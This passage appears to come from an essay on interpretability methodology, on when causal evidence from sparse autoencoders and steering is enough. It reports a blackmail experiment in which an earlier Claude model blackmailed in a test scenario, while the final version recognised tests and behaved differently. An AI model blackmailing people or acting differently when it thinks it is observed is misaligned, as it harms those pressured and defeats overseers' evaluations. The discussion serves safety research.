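Causal claims about a model's behavior always involve an assumption, but the evidence doesn't have to single out one explanation if all the remaining ones predict success on the real task. For example, two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might attribute an alarm to different latents and still give the same warnings. Knowing exactly what an edit does on one set of prompts also doesn't guarantee that it will have the same effect on another.

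The pragmatic view therefore works best when researchers can test a method on the real task, or something very close to it, and notice when it fails. A physicist, for example, can check predicted errors against simulated events and correct them. The view is harder to apply to rare or hidden misbehavior. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for their blackmail experiment, because the final version recognized the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Success in that scenario can't show whether steering toward "calm" would prevent blackmail by a model that believes the situation is real. Expecting the same result requires a reason to think that desperation would play the same role in that model.
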